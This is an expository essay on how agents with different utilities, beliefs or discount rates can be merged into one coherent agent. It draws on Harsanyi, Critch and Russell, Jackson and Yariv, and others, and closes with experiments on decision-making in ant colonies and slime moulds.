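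The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a merger must take this form if the parts and the merged agent all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for maximising expected utility, and the merged agent is indifferent between two options whenever every part is. The second requirement is called Pareto indifference. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states the theorem with a further condition, strong Pareto, under which the merged agent prefers any option that is better for some part and worse for none. Without strong Pareto, the weights could be zero or negative.

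A coin toss shows why the parts' utilities have to be added. Suppose stations A and B each rate their worst outcome 0 and their best 1, and each one's best outcome is the other's worst. A fair toss between these two outcomes gives each station an expected utility of 1/2. If a certain division also gives each station a utility of 1/2, both are indifferent between it and the toss, so the merged agent must be too. It must therefore value the division halfway between the toss's two possible results. A merged agent that multiplied the two utilities, or considered only the worse-off station, would instead prefer the division, because it would value the toss at 0 and the division at more than 0.

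The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that an agent merged this way can't value fairness in how a choice is made. If the merged agent is indifferent between A and B getting an indivisible good, it must also be indifferent between giving the good to A and tossing a coin for it. Many people think the toss is better when A and B are people. The objection matters less for two stations whose preferences depend only on what arrives.

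### Who sets the weights?

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine w. "Equal weights" has no definite meaning until the stations choose a common scale, because A could multiply all its utilities by ten without changing its preferences. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) scales every agent's utilities to the same range before adding them. The result then depends on which outcomes are on the list. If the stations add an outcome that A would love but will never get, rescaling shrinks the differences between A's other utilities, and A has less influence over the crates.

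*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights from further conditions, using what it calls polar alternatives. A polar alternative is the best option on the menu for one individual and the worst for everyone else, as "twelve crates to A" is for the stations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the merged agent values A's polar alternative at w and B's at 1 − w, so if it is indifferent between them, w must be 1/2. *Measure of Morality* derives equal weights from impartiality, the condition that it makes no difference which individual has which utility. An impartial outsider might accept either condition, but a station that already holds ten of the twelve crates has no reason to and can refuse to install the program.

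The stations might have agreed more easily just after the power cut, when neither knew which station it was. Each thought it was equally likely to be A or B, so it valued a crate at either station equally, which amounts to giving the two stations equal weight. Harsanyi defended equal weights in a similar way, by asking what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

### When the parts also have different beliefs

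The stations of team theory share their beliefs as well as their goal. If the parts hold different probabilities, the merged agent needs a set of beliefs as well as a utility function. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that a group can meet three modest-looking conditions only by adopting one member's beliefs and ignoring everyone else's. First, the group's beliefs must depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. Second, when all the members agree on the probabilities, the group must adopt them. Third, the group must never choose an option if every member thinks another is better.

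Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result within Savage's theory. Under weak Pareto conditions, the merged agent has to copy the preferences of a single part, and under strong Pareto no merger works. Mongin allows an exception if the parts have identical probabilities or identical utilities. The proofs also need technical assumptions, and other mergers may be possible without them.

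Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give an example of the difficulty. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

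A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum will never carry out this bet. The cake's colour has no effect on how much anyone will enjoy it, so once the robot sees the cake, it has no reason to treat a red one differently from a green one. It splits the cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives all of it to whoever has the greater weight.

Mongin called agreements like Alice and Bob's spuriously unanimous, since they want the same policy only because they disagree about the facts. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed in 2004 that a merger is possible if we don't require it to respect such agreements. The merged agent's utility function is then a weighted sum of the parts' utility functions, and its probabilities are a weighted average of the parts' probabilities. With equal weights, the robot gives each colour a probability of 1/2 and values the bet at 15 and the split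 at 20, so it splits the cake.

If the merged agent takes a new average of its parts' probabilities whenever they learn something, the result can differ from what it would get by updating its old average. Suppose A puts the chance of a storm at 0.8 and B at 0.2, and both then see a flare that is three times as likely before a storm as before calm weather. If the agent averages first, it starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.75. If the stations update first, they move to about 0.92 and 0.43, which average 0.68. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, avoids this by adding the parts' values but combining their probabilities geometrically. In this example, that means taking the square root of the product of the stations' odds. The combined odds are √(4 × 1/4) = 1 before the flare and √(12 × 3/4) = 3 after it, so the agent reaches 0.75 in either order. This rule also satisfies only a weaker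 Pareto condition.

Parts may be easier to merge if their beliefs are slightly vague. Suppose each part considers a range of probabilities and prefers one act to another only if every probability in its range favours that act. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) discusses an earlier theorem about such groups. If no probability lies in every member's range, the merged agent must give at least one member zero weight. So two stations with ranges of 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5 for a storm might be able to merge while giving weight to both, but stations with exact probabilities of 0.20 and 0.21 could not.

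### Weights that follow the better predictions

Critch and Russell keep the full Pareto condition and let the weights change. Each of the people or organisations that the agent serves, its principals, begins with a weight w_i. After the agent has observed o, it chooses the action that maximises

w_1 · P_1(o) · E_1[U_1 | o] + w_2 · P_2(o) · E_2[U_2 | o],

where P_i(o) is the probability that principal i gave to the observation beforehand, and E_i[U_i | o] is the utility that principal i now expects from the action. The agent therefore judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, and gives more weight to whoever predicted better. With equal starting weights, a red cake raises Alice's share of the weight to 90 per cent. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20. If the principals have the same beliefs, the weights never move and the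 rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

The shift can also be gradual. Suppose A and B merge with equal weights, will divide their stock after two days, and value their shares as Alice and Bob value cake. A thinks the sun has a 0.6 chance of being active on any day, and B thinks the chance is 0.4. After one active day A has 60 per cent of the weight, and after two it has 69 per cent. The program gives the whole stock to a station with more than two-thirds of the weight, so A gets everything after two active days and B gets everything after two quiet ones. If one day is active and the other quiet, they split it. Each station expects 20.4 from this policy, slightly more than the 20 from always splitting.

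To prove their result, Critch and Russell imagine a coin that decides at the start whether the world works as the first principal expects or as the second does, and whose utility counts. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for the other. The Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that would be best for a single agent that doesn't know how the coin landed. Such an agent has no reason to abandon its plan halfway through. But its values are odd, because it wants Alice to have red cakes and Bob to have green ones, although neither of them cares about colour. Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem doesn't rule out such an agent, because the theorem required the group's values to depend only on the members' values.

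The principals must also know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Stations that started with the same probabilities and shared all their readings would agree, so they would have nothing to bet on. The method is therefore mainly useful for parts with different origins.

Whether a merger should honour bets like these depends on who is arranging it. An outsider can point out that at least one of Alice and Bob must be badly mistaken about the cake, so their agreement is poor evidence that the bet is a good idea. But Alice and Bob decide whether to share a robot at all. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, considers two countries that could share a powerful AI system or race to build their own. They won't share one unless each country, judging by its own beliefs, finds the terms attractive. Stations A and B are in the same position,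 since both must agree before either installs the program.

However, whoever loses the bet will regret the bargain. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and would then prefer the even split. Critch and Russell accept that their approach could lead to better contracts only if the principals keep to them after the bets are settled. So the stations would need to lock the program before the first reading arrives.

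### Parts with different patience

Even parts with identical beliefs can be hard to merge if they discount the future at different rates. For example, the station whose two crew members discount by factors of 0.9 and 0.5 a day reverses its choices if it averages their discount weights again each day. Suppose it can have 10 units of supplies on one day or 12 the day after. The patient member always prefers the 12 and the impatient one always prefers the 10. The table shows the average value they place on each option.

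| Days until the smaller delivery | Group value of 10 units then | Group value of 12 units a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.75 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 4.27 | 4.31 |
| 2 | 5.30 | 5.12 |
| 0 | 10 | 8.4 |

The group plans to wait for the 12 but changes its mind two days before the smaller delivery. When both deliveries are far off, the impatient member gives them hardly any value, so the patient member's preference decides. As the deliveries come closer, the impatient member values them more, until its preference decides instead.

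Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that every weighted sum behaves like this if at least two members with different discount factors have positive weight and all members get the same utility from each day's goods. They also found that any combined utility function, whether or not it is a weighted sum, must use one member's discount factor and ignore everyone else if it is smooth, respects unanimous preferences and is time consistent by their definition. *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), the published version, reports that voting methods without a dictator produce intransitive choices, like Alex's circular ranking of computers.

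They also asked people in a laboratory to choose for others who had different discount factors. Three-quarters of these planners favoured the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent. About a third chose as if they were adding up the others' utilities.

A large enough group can reproduce hyperbolic discounting exactly. If the members' factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on goods t days away is

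∫₀¹ δᵗ dδ = 1/(1 + t),

which is the hyperbolic rule. A person who reverses plans in this way might therefore contain many competing motives, each of them perfectly consistent. Jackson and Yariv suggest this as an explanation of how individuals behave. The choices alone can't confirm it, because a single motive that discounts hyperbolically would make the same ones.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that a group can be time consistent without a dictator if it keeps the value it gave each calendar date on day 0. Jackson and Yariv's definition excludes this, because it assumes that the group applies the same rule on every date. Keeping the original values amounts to giving member i on day t a weight proportional to

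w_i · δ_iᵗ,

where w_i is the member's weight on day 0 and δ_i is their discount factor. Our station then sticks to its plan to wait for the 12, but the patient member has 64 per cent of the weight by day 1, 85 per cent by day 3 and nearly all of it by day 10.

On day 0 the impatient member has little to complain about, because they care very little about day 10 and so give up almost nothing by their own standards. By day 10 they care about that day's supplies as much as anyone but have practically no say. Millner and Heal illustrate the patient side's case with an example of 60-year-old twins. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, and they inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ten years later Ada has spent much more of hers. A planner who gave the twins equal weight again at that point would want to take some of Bertha's savings for Ada, although Ada has already had her half. Millner and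 Heal think that starting afresh with equal weights on each date may be more plausible for decisions between generations. A new crew member, for instance, didn't enjoy the early deliveries that the old one preferred.

Jackson and Yariv note that their problem resembles Mongin's, with dates in place of possible states of the world and discount factors in place of probabilities. The remedies also match, since each passing day changes the crew's weights exactly as an observation would under Critch and Russell's rule if the patient member had given that observation a probability of 0.9 and the impatient member 0.5. In both cases, the merged agent stays consistent by letting one part's influence shrink, and that part may later want to renegotiate.

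### Leaving successive selves separate

Successive selves can't meet to negotiate a merger, so they may have to act as separate players. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) reviews three strategies that Strotz described. A naive agent makes the plan that looks best now and doesn't expect to change it. The other two strategies are the remedies described earlier. A committed agent binds its later selves, and a sophisticated agent chooses the best plan that they will actually follow. The sophisticated agent's strategy is an intrapersonal equilibrium, meaning that each self's action is best by its own preferences, given that all later selves follow the strategy.

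Suppose a station can take one delivery from a depot, which offers 3 crates on day 1, 5 on day 2, 8 on day 3 and 13 on day 4. Each day, the station values a crate delivered that day in full and a crate delivered on any later day at half.

| Strategy | What happens | Crates |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to wait for 13, but on day 3 prefers 8 now to 13 tomorrow | 8 |
| Committed | Binds itself on day 1 to wait for 13 | 13 |
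| Sophisticated | Expects each later self to give in, so takes the first delivery | 3 |

The sophisticated station reasons backwards. Its day-3 self would take the 8 crates, but those are worth only 4 on day 2, so its day-2 self would take the 5. Those are worth 2.5 on day 1, so its day-1 self takes the 3. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed in 1999 that sophisticated agents can do worse than naive ones in this way. A paper by He and Zhou concludes that there is no common standard for deciding which type is better. The naive station does better here by accident, because its mistake about day 3 stops it from taking the 3 crates on day 1. The same mistake can do harm when waiting makes the rewards smaller.

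### Selves that don't trust each other

Selves can get stuck even if they all want the same total reward. The forum post *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* illustrates this with Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working. He would get more done if he went to bed early and worked well the next day, but he doesn't believe tomorrow's self would work, so he stays up to get something done tonight. Charlie stays up late too, even though she trusts her later selves. After a lazy day she feels too guilty to rest, which makes the next day lazy as well.

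In the post's mathematical model, each self chooses an action after seeing what earlier selves did, and all of them want to maximise the same discounted sum of rewards. Suppose the daily options are worth 0, 1 or 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. Every self expects its successors to choose 1 as long as everyone so far has, and to choose 0 forever if anyone does otherwise. Choosing 2 today is then worth 2 in total, while choosing 1 is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. So every self chooses 1 and is right about what the others will do, although choosing 2 every day would be worth 20.

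This trap depends on a threat that no self has any reason to carry out. If one self did choose 2, the next would gain nothing by choosing 0, even if it expected its successors to choose 0. Game theorists rule out such threats by requiring each player to choose well after every possible history, including those the players never expect. With exponential discounting and one shared reward, that requirement leaves only the best plan. It does not rule out the trap for two stations that must act at the same moment, because neither can see the other break the habit before it chooses.

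According to the post, the stricter requirement may not describe real agents, since people and institutions do sometimes carry out punishments that hurt everyone. The post conjectures that selves come to trust each other through a shared identity. A recovering alcoholic may refuse a drink because she sees herself as sober, without calculating how one drink would affect her later selves' expectations. The identity serves as a Schelling fence, a conspicuous line that each self can expect the others to respect. The post offers no proof, and an identity can also preserve a bad habit, as when Charlie and Dean, in the post's own examples, both stay up late because they see themselves as hard workers.

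### Markets and committees

Parts that remain separate don't have to be exploitable. Wentworth's forum post *Why Subagents?* describes a committee that changes its pizza order only if both members agree. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms, so the committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. It isn't indifferent between the two, because a small bonus wouldn't persuade the member who would lose a favourite topping. No single utility function represents these preferences, but nobody can use the committee as a money pump, because it never accepts a trade that makes either member worse off.

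Wentworth argues that such committees can represent any preferences without circles over a finite list of options, if we treat a missing preference as a wish to keep what one has. His main real-world example is a market. Suppose station A spends 80 per cent of its money on food and the rest on medicine, and station B does the reverse. If A has 60 units of money and B has 40, they spend 56 on food between them, but if B has the 60, they spend 44. The prices and the total amount of money are the same in both cases, so an observer who saw only those couldn't find one utility function behind the purchases. The amount spent on food depends on how the money is divided, which depends on past trades. Neither station will give its money to the other for nothing, so the market has no preference between the two divisions.

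*Why Subagents?* leaves uncertainty for later work, but uncertainty gives the members a reason to merge. Suppose the stations face one of two proposals with equal probability. One lowers A's utility by 1 and raises B's by 3, and the other lowers B's by 1 and raises A's by 3. A committee with vetoes will reject whichever comes up. If the stations agree beforehand to accept either, each gains 1 on average. An agent maximising the equally weighted sum of their utilities would also accept either, since both raise the total by 2. Critch and Russell prove more generally that, if the agent can choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. A committee that decides case by case may never be exploited, but it can miss gains that a merged agent would get.

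### Are shared values enough?

The stations could merge their values and still act separately. The researcher Richard Ngo and Wei Dai disagreed about such groups in the comments on Ngo's forum post *Distributed vs centralized agents*. Ngo contrasts centralised agents, which are more efficient, with distributed agents, whose parts have more autonomy and which cope better with surprises. Wei Dai asked where Ngo would place a group of fully independent agents with the same values. He thought such groups were likely to arise, either by copying or by a bargain in which everyone adopts compromise values, because their members have no reason to deceive each other.

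Ngo answered that sharing values is different from trusting each other, since the citizens of a dictatorship may all hate the dictator and still fail to act together. Wei Dai replied that these citizens don't share values in his sense, because each would prefer somebody else to take the risk. He meant agents with the same utility function over whole histories of the world and the same starting probabilities. Ngo agreed that the citizens were only a rough example, but maintained that even agents with identical, non-indexical utility functions could fail to cooperate if they weren't sure their values matched.

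A small calculation supports him. Suppose both stations have the same utility function, which values a crate at 10 if it is at A and 12 if it is at B. If A assigns probability q to B sharing this function, and expects B to waste the crate otherwise, the expected value of sending it is 12q. A will therefore keep the crate unless q is above 5/6, even though B does share the function. B may hold back its own crates for the same reason.

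They also disagreed about what makes cooperation possible. Ngo pointed to honesty boxes in small towns, where people who want different things still pay for what they take, and credited what he calls procedural values, such as honesty. Wei Dai thought ordinary game theory could explain this, because a thief risks their reputation for a cheap item. Ngo considers game theory the wrong framework for groups whose members have been trained to follow rules rather than to work out each action from their final goals.

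Ngo is right that a shared utility function isn't enough, since the stations had one and still never launched. But Wei Dai's proposal is stronger than the cases used against it. If the stations also have the same starting probabilities and decision rule, and can inspect each other's programs, A can raise q above 5/6 by reading B's code. People can't check each other's values so directly, which may be why they rely on honesty and reputation.

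## Do ant colonies and slime moulds choose coherently?

Biologists have tested whether ant colonies and slime moulds choose consistently when no one part is in charge. No ant chooses for the rest of her colony, yet when their nest breaks, they all have to move to the same new one. Acorn ants and rock ants, which belong to the genus *Temnothorax*, live in colonies small enough to fit inside a nut or a crack in a rock. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei, which spreads into a large mat and finds food by sending out tendrils, according to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*.

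### Two tests and a decoy

One test is transitivity, which rules out circular preferences like Alex's among the three computers. The other, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that adding a third option not change the preference between the first two. (This differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, which concerns gambles.) Preferences that fit a utility function pass both tests, because the function gives each option one number that doesn't depend on what else is available.

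Experimenters usually run the second test with a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the original two but not the other. These ants like dark nests with small entrances, so the following three nests would make a good test.

| Nest | Entrance | Interior |
|---|---|---|
| A | Large | Dark |
| B | Small | Bright |
| Decoy | Small | Brighter than B |

Suppose an ant gives a nest a point for each feature on which it beats a rival and subtracts a point for each on which it loses. With only A and B, each nest wins once and loses once, so both score 0. When we add the decoy, B beats it on darkness and ties on the entrance, which gives B a point. A beats the decoy on darkness but loses on the entrance, so it stays at 0. The ant now prefers B although neither A nor B has changed, a mistake it would avoid if it judged each nest separately.

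Some animals seem to choose by comparing the options with each other. Honeybees and hummingbirds that find two kinds of nectar equally attractive can come to favour one when a worse third kind appears. According to *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, individual honeybees also had intransitive preferences when they chose among artificial flowers that differed in height and sugar concentration.

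### Colonies resist the decoy, but lone ants don't

Edwards and Pratt (2009) gave acorn ants a choice between nests like A and B (*Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*). 26 colonies divided about equally between the two, according to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*. The researchers then added decoys and found no effect on the colonies' preferences.

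With so few colonies, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. If 26 colonies each chose A or B at random with equal probability, between 8 and 18 of them would choose A about 97 per cent of the time. An equal division could mean that each colony finds the nests equally good, or that half the colonies strongly prefer A and the other half B. A decoy is more likely to sway a colony that finds the nests equally good, so finding no effect would be stronger evidence of coherent choice in that case.

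Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, made a better comparison by giving the same problem to whole colonies and to isolated ants. The isolated ants changed which of the two good nests they preferred after encountering an unattractive decoy, while the colonies did not. The colonies' result is therefore harder to explain by a decoy too weak to influence any ant.

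A colony can average out its members' random errors, but not a bias that the decoy gives them all. Suppose each of 101 ants compares all the nests and has a 60 per cent chance of choosing B because of the decoy. If they decide by majority vote, the colony will choose B about 98 per cent of the time. Sasaki and Pratt therefore propose that the colony avoids the error by dividing up the work of choosing.

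### How a quorum settles the choice

*Ants more rational than humans* (2009) reports that most ants in a colony know of only one possible nest. An ant that hasn't seen the decoy can't use it to judge the others. The colony moves in several steps:

- About a third of its members go out as scouts, according to Goodland (2023), in *Ant Scattering*.
- A scout that finds a possible nest inspects it. The better the nest is, the more likely she is to accept it and start recruiting. Otherwise she keeps searching.
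- To recruit, she leads another ant to the nest in what biologists call a tandem run. The new arrival makes her own inspection and may start recruiting too.
- Once enough ants have gathered at one nest, they have a quorum. The scouts then stop leading ants one at a time and start carrying the rest of the colony there.

Suppose an ant that visits A or B has a 40 per cent chance of accepting it, and an ant that visits the decoy has a 10 per cent chance. If 100 ants inspect each nest, A and B gain 40 recruiters each and the decoy gains 10. Without the decoy, A and B would still have equal support. Chance and recruitment then determine which reaches a quorum first.

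In an experiment described by the University of Bristol, ant colonies chose between a poor nest nearby and a good one further away. Very few ants compared the two. Of the ants that visited the poor nest first, 41 per cent later switched to the good one, while only 3 per cent switched the other way. This pattern could arise if each ant checks whether the nest she is in is good enough and leaves if it isn't. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) used mathematical models and simulations to show that such a rule can account for how colonies choose, in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*. Biologists had previously thought that scouts also compared nests directly and hesitated longer over poor ones.

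A colony can appear to compare nests even when its members don't. Pratt (2005), in *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus*, found that colonies reject a mediocre nest when a good one is available but accept it when the alternative is worse, which is consistent with a fixed ranking of the three nests. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* reports that a model in which each ant simply accepts or rejects a nest reproduces the colony's behaviour.

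A colony can choose coherently even if each ant only accepts or rejects options, as long as some ants are harder to please than others. Suppose ten workers have standards from 1 to 10, and each accepts anything that meets her standard. An option of quality 7 gets seven acceptances and one of quality 4 gets four, whatever else is on offer. This count acts like a utility, so the majority's choices pass both tests. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, found that colonies of another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*, use this kind of mechanism when choosing between two options.

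*Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* concludes that single workers can still compare options, and suggests that this ability may help when a colony has split between two nests. It also warns that workers rarely make decisions alone and didn't evolve to do so. The lone ants in Sasaki and Pratt's experiment therefore had to do a job that a colony normally divides among many workers.

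### When colonies choose badly

Dividing the work also helps colonies choose among many nests. ASU News' *New research shows ants share decision-making to lessen 'information overload'* describes an experiment in which colonies and lone ants chose from either a few nests or many. The larger number overwhelmed the lone ants, but the colonies coped because each ant dealt with only part of the problem.

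But consistent choices aren't always good ones. Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) found in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* that colonies did better than lone ants when two nests were hard to tell apart, but not when the difference was obvious. The likely cause is positive feedback, in which each ant that commits to a nest makes others more likely to do so. Feedback combines many weak impressions into a clear decision, but Sasaki (2013) explains in *Psychology of a superorganism* that it can also commit a colony to the worse nest. If the first few recruiters happen to favour that nest, the colony may reach a quorum there before enough ants have found the better one.

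A colony's preferences can also change with experience. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* describes colonies choosing between a nest with a small entrance and a darker nest. At first, 10 of 26 colonies chose the small entrance. After they had chosen between nests that differed only in entrance size, 17 did. Among 28 colonies that had chosen between nests that differed only in darkness, the number choosing the dark nest rose from 16 to 19, a change small enough to be chance.

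Time consistency allows a preference to change when an agent learns something new, but it isn't obvious that what these colonies learned justifies a change. They learned which feature was useful for telling recent nests apart, which doesn't show that a small entrance is worth more, compared with darkness, than it was before. If the colonies' earlier and later choices reflect different weights on the two features, then resistance to decoys at one time doesn't guarantee consistent preferences over time.

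*Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026) says that individuals are susceptible to decoys and colonies aren't, but it cites the earlier experiments for this. Research on bees suggests that results from a few decoys may not generalise. Armand (2026), in *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees*, found no such effect from flowers without a reward, and mentions a 2024 study in which decoys influenced bumblebees through the rate of reward but not the concentration of nectar. Ant colonies might likewise resist decoys that differ in brightness but be vulnerable to other kinds.

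### The slime mould and the oatmeal

Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, ran both tests on *Physarum*. They offered it foods that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which can harm it. When it chose between two foods at a time, its preferences formed a consistent ranking, so it passed the transitivity test.

The slime mould failed the second test. According to National Geographic, slime moulds chose food with 3 per cent oatmeal in the dark about as often as food with 5 per cent oatmeal in bright light. Latty and Beekman then added a food with 1 per cent oatmeal in the dark. Few slime moulds chose it, but about 80 per cent now chose the 3 per cent food and about 20 per cent chose the 5 per cent food. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* notes that the slime moulds that showed this effect had been starving.

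The point system from the nest example predicts the direction of this change. Both foods beat the decoy on oatmeal, but the 3 per cent food ties with it on darkness while the 5 per cent food loses. A later experiment also suggests that *Physarum* makes comparisons. In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) gave it a version of the two-armed bandit, a problem in which a chooser must sample two sources to find out which yields more. They concluded that it compares the sources' quality and combines information from repeated samples.

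Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, offer an explanation that doesn't require any part of the slime mould to compare foods. When one of its tubes carries more fluid, the tube grows thicker and can carry more still. A simple version of their model is

dx_i/dt = φ · q_i · (1 + x_i)² / Σ_j (1 + x_j)² − x_i,

where x_i is the commitment to option i, q_i is the option's quality, and φ is the rate at which new commitments form. The squares make the feedback strong, because an option that gets ahead attracts a disproportionate share of new commitments. If we remove the squares, the feedback is weak. The table shows where commitment settles when φ is 2, the best option has a quality of 1.1, and every other option has a quality of 1.

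| Feedback | Number of options | Best option's share | Share of each other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | 80% | 20% |
| Strong | 3 | 49% | 26% |
| Weak | 2 | 55% | 45% |
| Weak | 3 | 37% | 31% |

With strong feedback, the best option has about four times as much commitment as the second when there are two options, but only about twice as much when there are three. With weak feedback, the ratio is about 1.2 in both cases. Nicolis and colleagues suggest that slime moulds have strong feedback and that ants, which recruit slowly by tandem runs, have weak feedback. This would explain why only the slime moulds' preferences shifted. They conclude that we should ask why a system uses strong feedback, rather than whether it is irrational.

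The model shows that adding an option can change preferences, but it doesn't easily explain the oatmeal result. If the 3 per cent and 5 per cent foods were equally attractive at first, they are interchangeable in the model, so a third food can't favour one over the other. An explanation based on comparing features works better here. The account of the ants is also only approximate, because their switch to carrying nestmates at a quorum is itself a sharp response to numbers.

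There may also be good reasons to let a third option affect a choice. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal that gets food as fast as possible can violate both tests, because the food it sees now may indicate what will be available soon. Suppose one berry is worth 5 and another is worth 3, but the second kind grows back overnight wherever there is a certain weed, which the animal never eats. An animal that can return tomorrow should take the first berry if there is no weed and the second if there is, since it will then get 6 over two days.

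Such an animal can have coherent preferences over whole outcomes, which include tomorrow's meal. The same could be true of the slime moulds if the weak oatmeal indicated something about food nearby. But without evidence that it did, this explanation is as easy to invent as the extra details that made the garden-party guest's choices look consistent.

### Does a scout want the best nest or her own?

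Ants in a colony mostly share interests, because they will all live in whichever nest they choose. The nuclei of a slime mould likewise share one cell and its food. The decoy and transitivity tests therefore don't show what happens when the parts have competing interests.

A scout carries nestmates to the nest she is at if enough ants are already there, so scouts at two nests can follow the same rule and carry ants in opposite directions. She may want the colony to have the best nest and treat the crowd as evidence that hers is good, or she may want the colony to live in the nest she found. The Bristol ants look more like they wanted the best nest, since many left the poor nest for the good one. But they would also have moved that way if each was only looking for a nest that met her standard.

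A colony split between two equally good nests would be a better test, since each group might try to bring the other to its own nest. But the ants might only be avoiding the effort of moving. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to make staying as much work as leaving, for instance by damaging both nests and offering each group an equally distant replacement.
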